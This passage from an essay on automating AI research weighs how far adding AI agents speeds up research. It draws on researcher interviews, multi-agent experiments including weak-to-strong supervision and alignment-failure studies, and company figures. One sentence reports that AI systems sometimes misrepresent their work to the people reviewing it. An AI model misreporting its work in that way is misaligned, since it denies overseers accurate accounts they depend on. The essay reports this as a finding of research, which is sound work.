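| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for three years' worth, about 3 times for ten years' worth |
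| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for three years' worth, 5 to 10 times for ten years' worth |

Forethought summarises the overall estimates as 2 to 20 times, although the first researcher's lowest answer was 1.5. The range from 1.5 to 20 corresponds to values of λ between about 0.06 and 0.44. All five estimates fall far short of a proportionate gain, which would be 900-fold. Most of the researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One also feared that the copies would add work by having to review each other's code, as happens when managers add engineers to a project.

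They disagreed most about how far better planning could make up for limited hardware. The third researcher thought that setting better priorities could speed up a project by 10 to 100 times, while the fifth put the gain at 5%. The interviewers found all five through their own contacts and think the answers best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress, so a wider sample might have given lower estimates. On the other hand, the interviews took place before AI agents could do much research, so none of the five had seen agents share a project.

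A larger set of interviews helps less with the size of the effect and doesn't narrow the range, because the interviewers didn't ask how much faster research would go with a given amount of labour. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke to 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than researchers at leading companies.

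### Experiments that add agents

Researchers can now test part of this directly by giving the same problem to different numbers of AI agents. *AIRA_2* (2026) tested one to eight agents on 30 past data-science contests. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used up to 100 agents on 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for AI chips and formalising a mathematical proof.

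Two safety experiments used several agents but did not vary the number. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. This imitates the problem people would face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. On the experiment's scale, 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The other is Chen and colleagues' experiment on ten alignment failures.

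| Experiment | Agents | Budget | Result | Where gains flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AIRA_2* | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | 72 hours, one chip per agent | After 24 hours, beat 57% of contestants with one agent, 71% with four and 72% with eight | After four agents |
| Wang and colleagues, separate agents | Up to 100 | 12 hours each | The best score kept rising, but slowly | 20 agents gave 60–94% of the gain from 100 |
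| Wang and colleagues, one large team | Up to 100 | 12 hours each | Worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks tried | Scores fell between 64 and 100 agents |
| Wen and colleagues | 9 | 800 agent-hours over five days, about $18,000 | 0.97, against 0.23 for two people who spent seven days tuning earlier methods | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 per failure | Up to 48 hours | Passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average | Not tested |

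At the smallest scale, adding agents can speed up work more than proportionately. In *AIRA_2*, four agents did as well after three hours as one did after 24, an eightfold speed-up from four times the labour. The margins of error are wide, but the result is at least consistent with proportionate gains. Doubling the number to eight achieved almost nothing more, and after 72 hours eight agents were half a point behind four.

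Each agent in *AIRA_2* also had its own chip, so hardware grew as fast as labour, much as it did at NASA. Hardware also kept pace with labour in *ENPIRE* (2026), where adding pairs of agents and robots sharply reduced the time needed to find a reliable way to train the robots. These experiments support a version of the test claim in which equipment grows with labour, but they don't show what agents can do with a fixed stock of chips.

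*AutoScientists* (2026) comes closer to answering that, because it counted experiments instead of hours. On a small language-model training task, a team of agents reached a given level of performance in 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. Extra thinking almost halved the experimental work, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument that abundant labour would waste less computing power. But *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found no gain from running four agents in parallel on a similar task, although they helped on three others. The setups differed, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast comes from how the team organised itself.

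Wang and colleagues explain the flattening with a simple formula. If agents work separately and a computer keeps the best result, the expected score is roughly:

average score + standard deviation × √(2 ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of agents and ln is the natural logarithm. By this formula, the best of 100 agents is about 3.03 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million is about 5.26. Ten thousand times the labour adds only about 2.2 standard deviations. Letting agents share their work can raise the average itself, which is why ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, with an average gain of 27% across all 12. One team of 100 does worse because it makes only one attempt, and larger teams don't reliably have a higher average.

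Even so, small gains in the best score can be valuable. On a task to formalise a proof, the average agent scored 3.5 out of 100, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19, and the best of ten teams scored about 55. Extra attempts help most where nearly all of them fail, as may be the case for important discoveries. But choosing the best of many attempts this way requires an automatic scorer. Conceptual alignment research has none, so more agents would produce more attempts without a way to tell which one to keep.

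Agents working in parallel can duplicate each other's work even when they share notes. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), two agents with shared notes built the same two features twice within 13 minutes. One had posted a note claiming the second feature, but the note could prevent duplication only if the other agent reread it in time. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared findings and had specialised roles wrote chip code that was 1% to 34% faster than code from agents that only shared findings. Coordination can also be expensive. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that a lead agent with helpers outperformed a single agent only after spending about four times the single agent's average cost.

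The safety experiments gave conflicting results on how much variety matters. When Wen and colleagues let nine agents choose their own directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few ideas and made slower progress than nine agents with different starting directions. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving five agents different human ideas to start from, and no link between the variety of the agents' ideas and their results. Sharing results did seem to help these agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where the agents read each other's results, the share of the possible improvement the agents achieved on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each figure comes from a single run.

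Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of research into hours. Their experiment doesn't test this, and it gives some reason for doubt, since even nine agents converged on the same ideas when they weren't given direction. One of the best methods also brought no measurable gain when the researchers tried it on a production model. Chen and colleagues had more success with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, their agent brought the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Research on safety failures that a benchmark can measure therefore seems to benefit from AI labour about as readily as capability research does, but nobody knows how thousands of agents would affect either.

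### Trammell's proposed experiment

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. His example is making NanoGPT, a small language model that researchers often use for tests, cheaper to train. Experimenters could then see at what population size extra agents mostly duplicate work, which would directly measure the parallelisation ceiling for that problem. They could also see whether better coordination tools raise the ceiling.

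A large population of agents finds the easy improvements sooner and then faces harder ones. This also slows progress, so the slowdown may look like an effect of crowding even when the agents don't interfere with each other at all.

Suppose ten agents take 20 hours to cut the cost of training by a tenth, and 100 agents do it in 5 hours. Both groups have solved equally hard problems, so the fourfold speed-up reflects only the extra labour and implies a λ of 0.6. If the experimenters instead compared the groups after 20 hours, they might find that the 100 agents had improved training only twice as much, because the second improvement was harder than the first. Treating this as a twofold speed-up would give a λ of 0.3. Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same milestone avoids confusing harder problems with a smaller speed-up.

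Agents also slow down for reasons specific to them. In *ResearchGym* (2026), their gains levelled off after about nine hours as they lost track of earlier work and spent more of their budget on retries. Wang and colleagues likewise found that doubling an agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score on one task only from 52.0 to 52.7. Setting short milestones or restarting agents at regular intervals would reduce this problem.

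To test the claim, the experimenters would have to hold the number of chips for experiments fixed while adding agents. They would also need well over 100 agents, because a gradual ceiling is almost undetectable until the number of agents gets close to it. Even then, the result would apply only to one small, easily scored problem. A developer's whole research programme should have room for more agents because it contains many separate problems, although that number may be reduced because computers can't score much of the work.

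### Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies are already adding AI labour to real research, and some publish figures about it. The share of Anthropic's research work done by AI with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If people did as much work in August as in March, the total grew by only about a third. On the same assumption, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise the AI share to 99%. The published figure doesn't include the total amount of work, or how much faster Anthropic's models improved as a result.

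OpenAI's figures bear more directly on the step that Steel's method picks out. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI said the increase coincided with heavier use of Codex, its coding agent, and more computing power. Labour and hardware therefore grew together again, and the figure doesn't show how many experiments taught anyone something useful. OpenAI also sorts its agents' activity into six phases of research, using a framework from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's own list divides the work into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each. Such detail is useful because a few tasks that AI can't do could hold up the rest. For instance, Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers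 can complete in hours or days.

Growth in code output is a poor guide to research progress for a similar reason. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half on work that has to accompany it, such as deciding what to test. If coding became instant, the researcher could at most double their useful work. Kwa explores what such limits imply for research as a whole in an analysis of Anthropic's reported growth in code output. One reader added that product teams can now test more ideas but still find good ones about as often as before.

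Companies also survey their staff about how much AI helps them. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on such a survey, and concluded that the survey was weak evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to these surveys.

None of these figures shows whether AI researchers have good ideas. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents still lack the creativity and judgement that open-ended research needs. It also warns that removing this limit may expose others that nobody has noticed because they aren't yet slowing research down.

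One test of originality would be to ask a model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it had not seen. Failure would show that a single instance falls short in quality, but a thousand instances might still find a better method by making many more attempts. Someone would then have to pick that method out of a thousand reports, some of them probably unreliable, since Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes misrepresent their work.

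Outside evaluators can also assess the speed-up itself, as METR did in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. But even an accurate figure for the pace of research would not settle the test claim without a matching figure for labour.

Suppose an evaluator found that a developer's research had become twice as fast, and that hardware made no difference. This would support the test claim only if AI had also roughly doubled the developer's effective research labour, so that λ was about 1 and the gain was proportionate. If labour had grown tenfold, λ would be about 0.3, and a 5,000-fold increase in labour would make research only about 13 times faster. The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published on automated research don't show how much labour has grown. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research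 spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. With those figures for several dates, and measurements of pace, analysts could begin to estimate λ from a surge that is already under way.
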